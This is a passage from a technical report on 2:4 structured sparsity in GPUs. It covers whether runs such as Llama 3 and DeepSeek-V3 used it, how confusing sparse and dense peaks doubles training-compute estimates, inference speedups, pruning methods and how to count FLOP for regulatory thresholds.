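The word "dense" in a model's description also doesn't show whether its weights are 2:4 sparse. Meta calls Llama 3 a "standard dense Transformer", but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* uses the term to contrast it with mixture-of-experts models. Such a dense model could still have 2:4 weights, and a mixture-of-experts model normally has no 2:4 pattern inside the experts it uses. Tao and colleagues, unusually, state that choosing experts does not make the weights 2:4 sparse, and that their MFU uses the dense peak instead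 of NVIDIA's doubled one.

The architecture rules out one method for Llama 3. Haziza and colleagues' approach depends on squared ReLU, while Llama 3 uses SwiGLU.

Published weights provide a more general test. If a model finishes training with 2:4 weights, at least half the values in its pruned matrices are zero, and anyone who downloads the model can count them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model didn't have the pattern, since Meng and colleagues had to prune it to 2:4. The test can't detect a run that starts with sparse steps and ends with dense ones, as in Madhyastha and colleagues' method.

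Hardware counters could detect such a run while it was in progress. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared MFU with counter readings for 608 training jobs, which ran on up to 5,888 H100s with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models. The counters record how much of the time the tensor cores are busy and how fast the clock is running. Multiplying the busy share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives a utilisation figure that doesn't depend on any published peak. This figure averaged 25.0 percent, and MFU against the dense peak averaged 25.1 percent. Dividing by the sparse peak would have halved the MFU, and the two figures would no longer have matched.

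If all of a job's multiplications were sparse, its MFU against the dense peak would be about double the counter reading, because MFU would include the skipped operations. Pedersen and colleagues found a 288-GPU job close to that ratio, with an MFU of 54.3 percent and a counter reading of 25.6 percent. The ratio came from a bug in Megatron-LM that overstated the size of the model's experts, and the corrected MFU was 18.5 percent. The largest discrepancies they examined all came from errors in counting operations.

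This is good evidence against heavy use of sparsity in those jobs. It is weaker evidence against sparsity in the forward pass alone, which could raise MFU by at most a fifth relative to the counters. Padding and repeated calculations, which the counters include and MFU leaves out, could hide a difference of that size.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) points out that halving the precision also doubles a chip's nominal speed, just as 2:4 sparsity does. DeepSeek chose lower precision, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a full section on its 8-bit training framework. Eight-bit formats can speed up all three of a layer's multiplications without a mask, while sparse weights can speed up only two. An H100 can combine the two techniques, so a run that used FP8 was not necessarily dense.

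Training software shows little sign of 2:4 sparsity. Tao and colleagues devote a chapter to optimisations they tried but did not adopt, such as moving activations to CPU memory, and 2:4 sparsity is not among them. In 2025, a year after Llama 3's release, Haziza and colleagues at Meta were still writing the software to time a whole sparse training step.

The evidence that Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Beam were trained densely is therefore largely the absence of any mention of sparsity. That absence is still informative. Meta's report explains why MFU fell by two percentage points when the number of GPUs doubled, so it would probably have mentioned a method that made training 10 or 20 percent faster, which would have been a much more important engineering result.

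There is less evidence about closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, describes its methods in *Estimation*. Its compute figure for GPT-4 relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training, and it gives such estimates an uncertainty of a factor of 31 in either direction. Nobody outside the company could detect a 1.2× speedup from sparsity in data that rough. Closed developers face the same technical obstacles as open ones, so their runs were probably dense too. But they also have the staff to write their own sparse software and little reason to tell competitors about it.

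### Pairing operations with the right peak

A utilisation figure is meaningful only if its numerator and denominator count operations the same way, so executed operations should be divided by the dense peak and dense-equivalent operations by the sparse peak.

Suppose an H100 multiplies 2:4 weights and executes 350 trillion operations per second. Counting the skipped ones as well, it gets through 700 trillion.

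| Operations counted (TFLOP/s) | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed, 350 | Dense, 989 | 35% |
| Dense-equivalent, 700 | Sparse, 1,979 | 35% |
| Dense-equivalent, 700 | Dense, 989 | 71% |
| Executed, 350 | Sparse, 1,979 | 18% |

The first two rows describe how busy the chip is, and they agree. The last two mix the counts. Both 71 and 18 percent are possible, so a reader who sees only the percentage may not notice the mistake.

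When a model's weights are dense, the number of operations executed equals the dense-equivalent number. Dividing Llama 3's operations per second by the sparse peak gives a utilisation of 20 percent, but the run couldn't have reached that peak with dense weights. The utilisation of a dense run should be calculated from the dense peak.

Training with 2:4 weights would usually mix sparse and dense multiplications, so neither peak would be right for the whole run. Pedersen and colleagues solved a similar problem for a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. They divided the total number of operations by the time the chip would need if it did each kind at its own peak. The same method works for sparsity. If only the forward pass is sparse, a third of a layer's dense-equivalent operations run at up to 1,979 TFLOP/s and the rest at up to 989:

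3 / (1/1,979 + 1/989 + 1/989) ≈ 1,187 TFLOP/s

That is 1.2 times the dense peak, the same as the speedup ceiling for a sparse forward pass.

The peak and the utilisation rate also have to refer to the same number format. The H100's dense 8-bit peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as its sparse 16-bit peak, so using 1,979 in a calculation isn't always a mistake. It is a mistake to multiply it by a utilisation rate measured against the dense 16-bit peak, as DeepSeek's rates are. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of 4-bit training, labels its measure "BF16 MFU" whatever format the chip uses. It divides by the GB200's dense peak, which it gets by halving NVIDIA's sparse figure.

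### Doubling Llama 3's training compute

Llama 3 405B makes a good test of the hardware-based estimate because Meta has published both the GPU time and the total compute. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of Meta's model card, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. At 40 percent utilisation, the dense peak gives:

30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

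An estimator who takes the H100's peak from NVIDIA's product page would use 1,979 teraFLOP/s instead of the dense 989 and get 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 2.3 times Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25, while the dense estimate is about 16 percent too high.

The error comes from combining the sparse peak with a utilisation measured against the dense peak. Utilisation measured against the sparse peak would be 20 percent instead of 40, which would offset the doubled peak.

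| Peak (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, 989 | 40% | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Sparse, 1,979 | 20% | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| Sparse, 1,979 | 40% | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Dense, 989 | 20% | 2.2 × 10^25 |

In practice the cancellation is unlikely, because published utilisation rates for large runs nearly always use the dense peak.

The remaining 16 percent has more ordinary causes. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take 26.4 million GPU-hours, about 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists. Some of the difference must be lost time, since Meta's report records more than 400 interruptions, most often caused by faulty GPUs and their memory. The long-text stage also ran more slowly.

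Attention may account for another part of the gap. In its benchmark instructions for the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9 percent more than six operations per parameter per token would give. If Meta included attention in its 400 TFLOP/s but not in its total compute, that alone would explain more than half of the gap.

By Reflection's figures, only 77 percent of Beam's 21.9 days of pre-training went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to failures, restarts, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Multiplying the number of GPUs, the days, the dense peak and the average MFU of 18 percent gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Allowing for the lost time reduces this to 3.6 × 10^24, close to the 3.3 × 10^24 calculated from Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens.

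DeepSeek-V3's training lost very little time. At 272.8 billion tokens per day, processing its 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.67 million GPU-hours, and all of training took 2.79 million. The hardware-based estimate is still 18 percent above the operation-counting one, mostly because DeepSeek's 38.9 percent utilisation figure includes attention. Counting only the parameters' operations gives 342 TFLOP/s per GPU and reduces the gap to about 4 percent.

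| Run | From parameters and tokens, or reported | From hardware, dense peak | From hardware, sparse peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 405B | 38 × 10^24 | 44 × 10^24 | 88 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Beam, after lost time | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |

All three dense estimates are within a fifth of the figure from the other method, and all three sparse estimates are more than twice that figure. If the two methods' results differ by a factor of two or more, the first things to check include whether the estimate used the dense or the sparse peak, and whether the number of GPU-hours is right. The model card's total of 39.3 million hours covers three Llama models, so using it for the largest one alone would raise the estimate by 27 percent.

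### The mistake in software and in print

In its benchmark instructions, NVIDIA tells users to calculate MFU with the dense peaks rather than the sparse ones, which means 989 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s for FP8.

Software that calculates MFU can hide the choice of peak. Lightning AI's *Source code for lightning.fabric.utilities.throughput*, part of a popular toolkit for training models, contains a table of peaks by chip. It lists the H100 SXM at its dense 989.4 TFLOP/s but the H200 SXM at 2,000, which is the sparse figure. The chips have the same dense peak, so a job running at 400 TFLOP/s would have an MFU of 40 percent on the H100 and 20 percent on the H200. Somebody comparing the two could conclude that the H200 was badly set up.

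The wrong H200 entry may do less damage than it could, because the code uses it only when the chip's name contains "sxm1". The 1 looks like a footnote mark copied from the datasheet. If the name doesn't match any entry, the program gives a warning instead of a peak.

The table's H100 NVL entry, 1,978.8 TFLOP/s, is also double the SXM one, more likely because it counts two GPUs as one than because of sparsity. Its ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit figures are doubled too, and 2:4 sparsity doesn't affect those.

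Study notes on aarnphm.pages.dev could lead a reader into the Llama 3 error above. They give the H100's theoretical BF16 speed as 1,978 TFLOP/s and, a few lines later, Llama 3's utilisation as 38 to 43 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 750 to 850 TFLOP/s per GPU, roughly twice what Meta measured.

Dense peaks are also sometimes mislabelled as sparse ones. *The Role of High-Performance GPU Resources in Large Language Model Based Radiology* (2025) describes the A100's dense peak of 312 TFLOP/s as a figure "with sparsity". Anyone who halved it to remove the sparsity would get 156 TFLOP/s and underestimate training compute by half. The same paper lists AMD's MI250X at 0.38 PFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and more than 1.3 PFLOP/s with structured sparsity. The second figure is about 3.4 times the first, but 2:4 sparsity can at most double a peak. The larger figure matches the dense peak of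 a later chip, the MI300X.

### What estimators do

Epoch AI prefers to estimate operations from a model's size and training data when it can, because hardware-based estimates usually require an assumption about utilisation. This method also avoids the doubling error because it doesn't use peak throughput. For mixture-of-experts models, Epoch AI counts only the active experts.

When the necessary details are missing, Epoch AI estimates training compute by multiplying chip-time by peak throughput and a utilisation rate, typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. It tells estimators to take the peak for the right number format from hardware documentation, but doesn't specify dense or sparse. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that took about 2,500 days of V100 time. With a peak of 125 TFLOP/s and 30 percent utilisation, the estimate is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The V100 predates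 2:4 sparsity and has only one 16-bit tensor core peak, but for an H100 the estimator must choose between the dense and sparse peaks.

The formula needs the dense peak because the utilisation range is based on it. Llama 3's 38 to 43 percent and DeepSeek-V3's 39 to 44 percent fall within that range only because both are calculated from the dense peak. With the sparse peak, which is twice as high, the equivalent range would be 15 to 25 percent.

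A doubled estimate could still go unnoticed because Epoch AI's most reliable category, "confident", allows for a factor of three in either direction. But that uncertainty is meant to cover unknowns such as the exact utilisation. Using the wrong peak shifts every affected estimate in the same direction, so averaging over many models would not remove the error.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the computing power of leading AI companies up to December 2027, assumes 40 percent MFU, a rate that also fits only dense peaks. Using sparse peaks throughout would double the compute figures but leave the projected 40-fold growth in the leading company's compute unchanged, because the error cancels in a ratio. But using sparse peaks for Blackwell and dense ones for Rubin, for example, would make growth look half as large as it was.

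## 2:4 sparsity in running trained models

Running a trained model, known as inference, avoids most of the problems that 2:4 sparsity causes in training. The weights no longer change, so a developer can prune and compress them once, before deployment, as PyTorch points out. Inference also has no backward pass, so the 2:4 pattern has to hold along only one dimension of each weight matrix, and every multiplication by a weight matrix can be sparse. This raises the maximum speedup for those layers to 2×, from the 1.5× that sparse weights allow in training.

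### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

A language model processes its whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode). In 16-bit arithmetic, each weight takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a layer that processes 2,000 tokens together does about 2,000 operations for each byte of weights it reads. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its tensor cores busy, so arithmetic is the main limit on prefill. A server that generates answers for 64 users at once processes only 64 tokens per step, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights from memory.

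In decode, then, sparsity helps mainly by making the weights smaller, which limits the gain to the compression ratio, 2k/(k + 2) for k-bit weights. This ratio is 1.78× at 16 bits, 1.6× at 8 bits and 1.33× at 4 bits.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* gives timings for both cases, using the layer shapes of Llama 3.1 8B. The L40S is a smaller data-centre card from the same period as the H100, and the RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell workstation card.

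| GPU | Format | Speedup, 2,048–16,384 tokens | Speedup, 16–128 tokens | Memory ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L40S | BF16 | 1.63 | 1.72 | 1.78 |
| L40S | FP8 | 1.65 | 1.46 | 1.60 |
| H100 | BF16 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 1.78 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1.42 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | BF16 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | FP8 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

The L40S comes close to the limit set by memory, but the H100 runs small 16-bit multiplications more slowly with sparsity than without it. The likely cause is NVIDIA's sparse library rather than memory, since the sparse version reads fewer bytes.

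Whole models gain less than single layers. The same study served Llama 3.1 8B and Sparse Llama, a 2:4 version of it, on one H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine. Prefill speeds are for 64 prompts of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Weights (GiB) | Prefill (thousand tokens/s) | Decode, 1 request (tokens/s) | Decode, 64 requests (tokens/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, BF16 | 15.0 | 41.4 | 136 | 6,424 |
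| 2:4, BF16 | 9.3 | 40.7 | 115 | 6,477 |
| Dense, FP8 | 8.5 | 58.9 | 198 | 8,556 |
| 2:4, FP8 | 6.1 | 74.6 | 234 | 9,914 |

In FP8, sparsity made prefill 1.27 times as fast and decode 1.16 to 1.18 times as fast. In BF16, it gave essentially no speedup and slowed single requests by 15 percent.

Memory use explains part of the shortfall. The drop from 15.0 to 9.3 GiB in the memory column implies that pruning can shrink about 13 GiB of the 16-bit model. The other 2 GiB are two tables of about 1 GiB each that convert tokens to numbers and back, and Sparse Llama leaves both dense. The model reads one of these tables in full for each token it generates, so the whole-model 8-bit speedup is at most (6.5 + 1) / (4.06 + 1), or about 1.48×. The measured 1.18× is still well below that.

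### How pruning methods choose the zeros

Choosing which weights to remove by size alone ignores the inputs they multiply. A small weight can affect the output more than a large one if its input is much larger. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, take the inputs into account, and the survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) credits them with showing that patterns such as 2:4 were feasible in large language models.

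Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the typical size of its input. Suppose a group has the weights 6, −1, 2 and 5, and typical input sizes of 1, 10, 4 and 1. The scores are 6, 10, 8 and 5, so Wanda keeps −1 and 2, while pruning by absolute value alone would keep 6 and 5.

SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. If two inputs are always equal and their weights are 3 and 1, it can delete the 1 and raise the 3 to 4 without changing the layer's output. Real inputs are only partly correlated, so the method looks for the adjustment that changes the output least. Both methods are one-shot, meaning they prune a finished model without training it further, and they need only a little sample text to measure the inputs. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens.

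Both also work on one layer at a time, and small errors in each layer can add up to a large one in the model's answers. MaskLLM (2024) instead learns the masks by training, based on how well the whole model predicts text. It keeps the weights fixed and learns which of the six possible 2:4 patterns to use for each group.

Recent work mostly continues in that direction. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) learns which weights to keep by sampling subsets of them in a way that lets gradients through. It uses about 2 billion tokens, several thousand times as many as the one-shot methods, and tests Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. *SparseForge* (2026) starts with a soft mask, which can keep part of a weight, and gradually hardens it. The paper argues that mask quality limits 2:4 models more than the amount of retraining does.

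Neural Magic, which Red Hat has since bought, made Sparse Llama by pruning Llama 3.1 8B with SparseGPT and then retraining it to imitate the dense original, a technique called distillation. Retraining takes more compute than pruning alone. According to Red Hat (2025), it took 13 billion tokens and 26 hours on 32 H100s, or 832 GPU-hours. Meta pretrained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

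### Accuracy with and without retraining

The next table, also from *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compares four versions of Llama 3.1 8B in FP8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. GSM8K tests models on school maths problems. This comparison used 250 of them, so scores are uncertain by about 6 points.

| Version | Perplexity | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dense | 6.36 | 55% |
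| 2:4 from SparseGPT, no retraining | 17.82 | 3% |
| The same, retrained on 1 billion tokens | 8.25 | 31% |
| Sparse Llama, retrained on 13 billion tokens | 8.19 | 63% |

One-shot pruning leaves this model close to useless for maths. The versions in the third and fourth rows have almost the same perplexity, but one solves half as many problems as the other. Most papers on pruning report perplexity, so their results may overstate how much of a model's ability survives.

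The comparison also complicates SparseForge's argument, because Sparse Llama started from SparseGPT masks too, and its maths performance recovered with more training on different data. Better masks could still reduce the retraining needed.

The GPU-cloud company HPC-AI tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent. A dense model scored 66.7 percent, which fell to 40.4 percent after one-shot SparseGPT. A fine-tuned version of Sparse Llama scored 60.4 percent. HPC-AI skipped retraining because, it said, retraining typically takes resources comparable to pretraining. It can take far less, since Sparse Llama needed only 832 GPU-hours.

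Red Hat says that Sparse Llama retains 98.4 percent of the dense model's average score on six tests. Its score fell from 65.4 to 60.6 on MMLU and from 44.2 to 40.9 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but rose from 50.7 to 56.3 on GSM8K, a maths test. Pruning is unlikely to have improved the model's maths, so the gain probably comes from the data used in retraining. Without GSM8K, the model retains 96.4 percent of the dense model's average.

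Fine-tuning for a single task closes more of the accuracy gap between sparse and dense models. After the same fine-tuning, Sparse Llama scored 66.9 percent on GSM8K against 66.3 for the dense model, and 49.1 against 48.5 on a programming test. Tuli, Sikka and colleagues (2025) likewise promise at least 99 percent recovery of accuracy from a similar procedure in *Axolotl meets LLM Compressor*. 2:4 sparsity therefore looks safest in a model used for one task, because the developer can test the abilities that task needs.

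### Speedups from Sparse Llama

Red Hat reported a headline speedup of up to 3× for Sparse Llama, but most of that came from quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits. The test combined 2:4 sparsity with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The table gives average speedups over the dense 16-bit model for seven uses, such as code completion and summarization.

| GPU | One request at a time: 4-bit | 4-bit and 2:4 | Maximum throughput: 4-bit | 4-bit and 2:4 |
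| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A5000 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| A6000 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| A100 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

When the server handled one request at a time, sparsity contributed a factor of 1.1 to 1.2, which is reasonable given the 4-bit memory ceiling of 1.33×. Sparsity contributed slightly more at maximum throughput, where the server handles many requests together and arithmetic matters more.

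Compared with dense BF16, Red Hat (2024) reported 1.7 times lower latency and 1.5 times as many queries per second for FP8 on the H100. It attributed a 30 percent reduction in latency to sparsity alone, "on average" in the article's summary but "up to" that figure in the body. "Up to" fits the later test better, since a 1.18× speedup reduces latency by only 15 percent.

Other published figures fall in the same range. *D^2Prune* (2026) measured a speedup of about 1.3× for the linear layers of LLaMA-2-7B on an A100. Red Hat's model card for *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-tldr-2of4*, a version fine-tuned to summarize posts, reports speedups of up to 1.6× with quantization and no significant gain from sparsity alone.

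### MLPerf's rules and NVIDIA's pruned Llama 2 70B

Buyers often compare AI hardware with MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. In its closed division, all entries use the same model. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* require at least 99 or 99.9 percent of the reference accuracy, depending on the task, and forbid changes to the weights other than quantization. An entry with pruned weights must go in the open division, which allows different models and retraining.

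*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) explains the concern that compressing a model and removing weights can speed it up but can also drastically reduce its quality. The rule makes closed results easier to compare, but it also means that a chip's doubled peak throughput for 2:4 weights doesn't help those results unless the reference model already has the 2:4 pattern.

In its 2024 open-division entry, NVIDIA applied 2:4 sparsity to Llama 2 70B on H100s, pruning all the attention and feed-forward blocks without fine-tuning. Throughput was 33 percent higher than in NVIDIA's closed-division entry, and the model still met the 99.9 percent accuracy target.

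The speedup came partly from memory savings. The pruned model was 37 percent smaller, which matches the 8-bit compression ratio, so the weights and the stored context fit on a single H100. NVIDIA no longer had to split each layer across GPUs, which removed the communication between them. A model that already fits on one chip would not get this benefit.

The pruned model also gave shorter answers, which would inflate answers per second but not tokens per second. NVIDIA didn't say which measure its 33 percent figure used. The accuracy target also didn't detect this change in behaviour.

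Differences in the models and tests may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B after one-shot pruning. Larger models generally tolerate pruning better, and Red Hat found that recent models, which have trained on far more text for their size, are highly sensitive to it. MLPerf's test is also less strict, because it compares a model's answers with reference texts rather than checking whether a maths answer is correct. NVIDIA's entry is good evidence that the hardware works, but it gives little support to the idea that current models don't need retraining after pruning.

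In the following round, NVIDIA pruned Llama 2 70B differently. It cut the model from 80 layers to 32, narrowed the feed-forward blocks, and fine-tuned the model to recover accuracy. The result is a smaller dense model that runs faster on any chip and doesn't need sparse tensor cores.

### Fewer bits or more zeros

A developer who wants a faster model can also quantize it further, which is the better first step on most hardware. Halving the number of bits doubles a chip's nominal speed, as 2:4 sparsity does, and also halves the model's size. 2:4 sparsity shrinks the model by less than half because it has to store the indices of the remaining weights.

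Including their indices, 2:4 weights with 8-bit values take as much memory as dense 5-bit weights, and those with 4-bit values take as much as dense 3-bit weights. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* compares the error of each pair on normally distributed values. For the integer formats, the bit counts include a scale factor shared by each group of 128 values.

| Bits per weight | 2:4 version | Error | Dense version | Error |
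| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.0 or 8.1 | 16-bit values | 36.4% | 8-bit | 0.6% |
| 5.1 | 8-bit values | 36.4% | 5-bit | 5.5% |
| 4.1 | 6-bit values | 36.4% | 4-bit | 11.7% |
| 3.1 | 4-bit values | 37.3% | 3-bit | 27.4% |

The 2:4 error hardly changes with bit width because nearly all of it comes from the deleted values, and storing the remaining values more precisely doesn't restore them. The dense error roughly doubles with each bit removed, but would exceed the 2:4 error only below 3 bits.

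The ranking was the same for real models. At the same nominal speed, 2:4 weights in 16-bit arithmetic had about seven times the error of dense FP8 weights and activations, and ran at only 0.74 to 0.89 times the speed. In the 15 comparisons where the two approaches had the most similar errors, 2:4 was never significantly better on GSM8K and was significantly worse in seven.

These errors are for pruning without retraining, so the comparison favours quantization. But retraining costs money and doesn't make the model faster. Sparse Llama recovered accuracy, but in the vLLM test the dense FP8 model still beats the 16-bit sparse one in every speed column and is slightly smaller.

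FP8 and 2:4 sparsity can also be combined. The H100 has no tensor core format below 8 bits for language models, so a developer who has already moved to FP8 can only go faster by adding sparsity. Sparse Llama's 1.27× speedup comes from adding sparsity to FP8, which is the best case for 2:4 at present.

Blackwell chips support a lower-precision format, FP4, and sparse FP4 ran 1.4 times as fast as dense FP4 on the RTX PRO 6000. For sparse FP4, however, the hardware divides every eight weights into four neighbouring pairs and keeps two whole pairs, which allows six possible masks, compared with 36 for ordinary 2:4.

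In the earlier example row (6, −1, 2, 5, 1, −4, 3 and 0), ordinary 2:4 kept 6, 5, −4 and 3. The paired pattern keeps 6, −1, 2 and 5, losing −4 and 3. In Llama 3.1 8B, one-shot pruning to pairs raised perplexity from 6.98 to 108.83, compared with 21.74 for a simulated FP4 version with ordinary 2:4. After retraining on a billion tokens, the paired model solved 13 percent of GSM8K problems, against 46 percent for dense FP4. Converting Sparse Llama to the paired pattern also ruins the model, because it discards a third of the remaining weights.

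### Pruning attention while the model runs

NVIDIA's Rubin applies 2:4 sparsity to attention scores during inference, so the weights don't need pruning. The same study tried this method, which keeps the two largest of every four scores, on earlier chips. Perplexity for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 7.23 to 7.29, which supports NVIDIA's claim that the approximation is mild.

On the H100, with 16,384 tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, the sparse multiplication alone was 1.73 times as fast as the dense one, but only 0.38 times as fast once the time to prune and compress the scores was included. Rubin's advantage therefore depends on pruning and compressing the scores in almost no time.

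### Software support and published models

Support for 2:4 weights has shrunk in open-source software. vLLM used to run them with 4-bit and 8-bit values on NVIDIA's Ampere, Ada and Hopper GPUs. Its maintainers removed the 4-bit sparse code in January 2026 and the remaining 2:4 code in March. The release notes for version 0.19.0 list the second removal. LLM Compressor, vLLM's companion tool for preparing models, has also dropped the format "due to lack of hardware support and usage".

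Low usage of 2:4 sparsity is more plausible than a lack of hardware support. NVIDIA still includes sparse tensor cores in its chips, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists AMD's GPUs and Meta's MTIA accelerators among the other hardware with 2:4 support. However, Blackwell uses a different sparsity pattern for FP4, so existing 2:4 models can't use the newer chips' fastest mode. *SpenseGPT* attributes slow adoption to the fixed 50 percent sparsity, which either noticeably reduces accuracy or requires a lot of training.

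The hardware makers' software still supports the format. NVIDIA has offered it in TensorRT, its inference software, since version 8.0, though users have to turn it on with a flag. NVIDIA also used TensorRT's sparsity tools for the MLPerf entry, which ran on H100s, but a benchmark entry doesn't show that customers use them. Tencent's offline search service is better evidence of customer use. NVIDIA says it ran 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast with 2:4 sparsity and quantization together. AMD was still promoting its sparse library in February 2026, when *Unlocking Sparse Acceleration on AMD GPUs with hipSPARSELt* (Huang and Liao, 2026) presented 2:4 sparsity as a way to meet the growing demands of models such as LLaMA.

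Sparse Llama and its fine-tuned versions remain available to download. The model card, Neural Magic's *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4*, advertises "2x model size and compute reduction", though the memory needed for the 16-bit weights shrinks by a factor of only 1.6. Users who want the speedup from vLLM now need a release older than 0.19. In the H100 test, the same weights stored in a dense format ran within 3 percent of the dense model's speed, so users without the sparse code get the accuracy loss without the speedup.

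Red Hat now publishes mainly quantized models. LLM Compressor's page links to Red Hat's 8-bit or 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but to no 2:4 models.

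## Counting dense or nonzero operations for sparse models

The dense-equivalent, executed and nonzero operation counts are equal for a dense model but can differ by a factor of two for a model with 2:4 weights. This difference can put a training run above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, by one count and below it by another.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and keeps its weights in the 2:4 pattern from the first step to the last. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the developer can prune every parameter, and ignore attention. Over the whole run, each of the three training multiplications comes to:

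2 × 150 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The table adds them up under each count, in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Multiplication | Dense-equivalent | Executed, chip skips zeros | Executed, mask only simulated | Nonzero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward pass | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Input gradient | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Weight gradient | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 6.75 |

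The dense-equivalent count ignores the zeros, so it is the usual 6 × parameters × tokens, or 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP.

The number of operations executed depends on the chip and the software. If the mask is transposable, a sparse tensor core can skip half the operations in the forward pass and the input gradient but none in the weight gradient, so the total is 9 × 10^24. If the mask works only for the forward pass, the total is 1.125 × 10^25. If software only simulates the mask, the chip executes all 1.35 × 10^25 operations.

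The nonzero count is 6 × 75 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.75 × 10^24 operations. It also halves the weight-gradient operations, because only half of the gradient's entries belong to weights the model keeps. With straight-through training, this omits 2.25 × 10^24 useful operations, because the gradients of pruned weights determine which of those weights return. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), a study of sparse training by Microsoft Research and two universities, describes these gradients as necessary to its method.

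### Resources used

Executed operations are the natural measure of the computation a run used. However, training software often repeats the forward pass to save memory, which in the example would add 2.25 × 10^24 operations and raise the total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.125 × 10^25. A developer who reports executed operations should therefore state whether they include repeated work.

The other qualification is that sparse operations take longer than dense ones on current GPUs. At 40 percent of the H100's dense peak, a dense version of the example would take about 9.5 million GPU-hours. The whole-model speedups that Mozaffari and colleagues measured, 1.13× to 1.25×, would reduce this to between 7.6 and 8.4 million. An outsider who multiplied those hours by 40 percent of the dense peak would get 1.08 to 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the chips executed. Estimating the time from the nonzero count would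 give 4.7 million hours, a reduction that no method in the training studies comes close to. The nonzero count is therefore the worst of the three for estimating chips, electricity or money on GPUs.

The nonzero count is a better measure on hardware that can skip a zero anywhere, such as the CS-2 from the chip company Cerebras. In *SPDF*, Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used the CS-2 to pre-train a GPT model with 1.3 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. A random mask, fixed at the start, removed half or three quarters of the weights in each linear layer. The researchers calculated that the dense model needed 2.36 × 10^20 FLOP, the 50 percent sparse one 1.42 × 10^20 and the 75 percent sparse one 9.48 × 10^19.

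Removing half the weights left 60 percent of the operations because attention, which accounts for 13.3 percent of the dense model's arithmetic, and the vocabulary tables, which account for 6.8 percent, do not shrink. The simple formula, 6 × nonzero parameters × tokens, gives 1.01 × 10^20 operations if half of all parameters are zero, so it would undercount the operations by more than a quarter even on hardware built for sparsity.

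### What sparse weights are worth in capability

Regulators and forecasters mostly care about training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do. To compare sparse and dense models on that basis, one can find the size of dense model that reaches the same loss on the same data and assign that model's training compute to the sparse model.

The most systematic evidence comes from Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*. They trained 112 image models and 48 language models with 0, 50, 75 or 87.5 percent of the weights at zero. The language models had between 1.3 and 85 million nonzero weights. Each sparse run was dense for the first quarter of training, lost its smallest weights gradually over the next half and kept a fixed sparsity in the last quarter. The losses fit this formula:

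Loss = (p(1 − S)^q + r) / N^β + (k/D)^γ + L₀

S is the share of weights at zero, N the number of nonzero weights and D the amount of data. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs. Sparsity appears only in the first term, so it acts like a multiplier on model size that is the same for any amount of data. The multiplier is:

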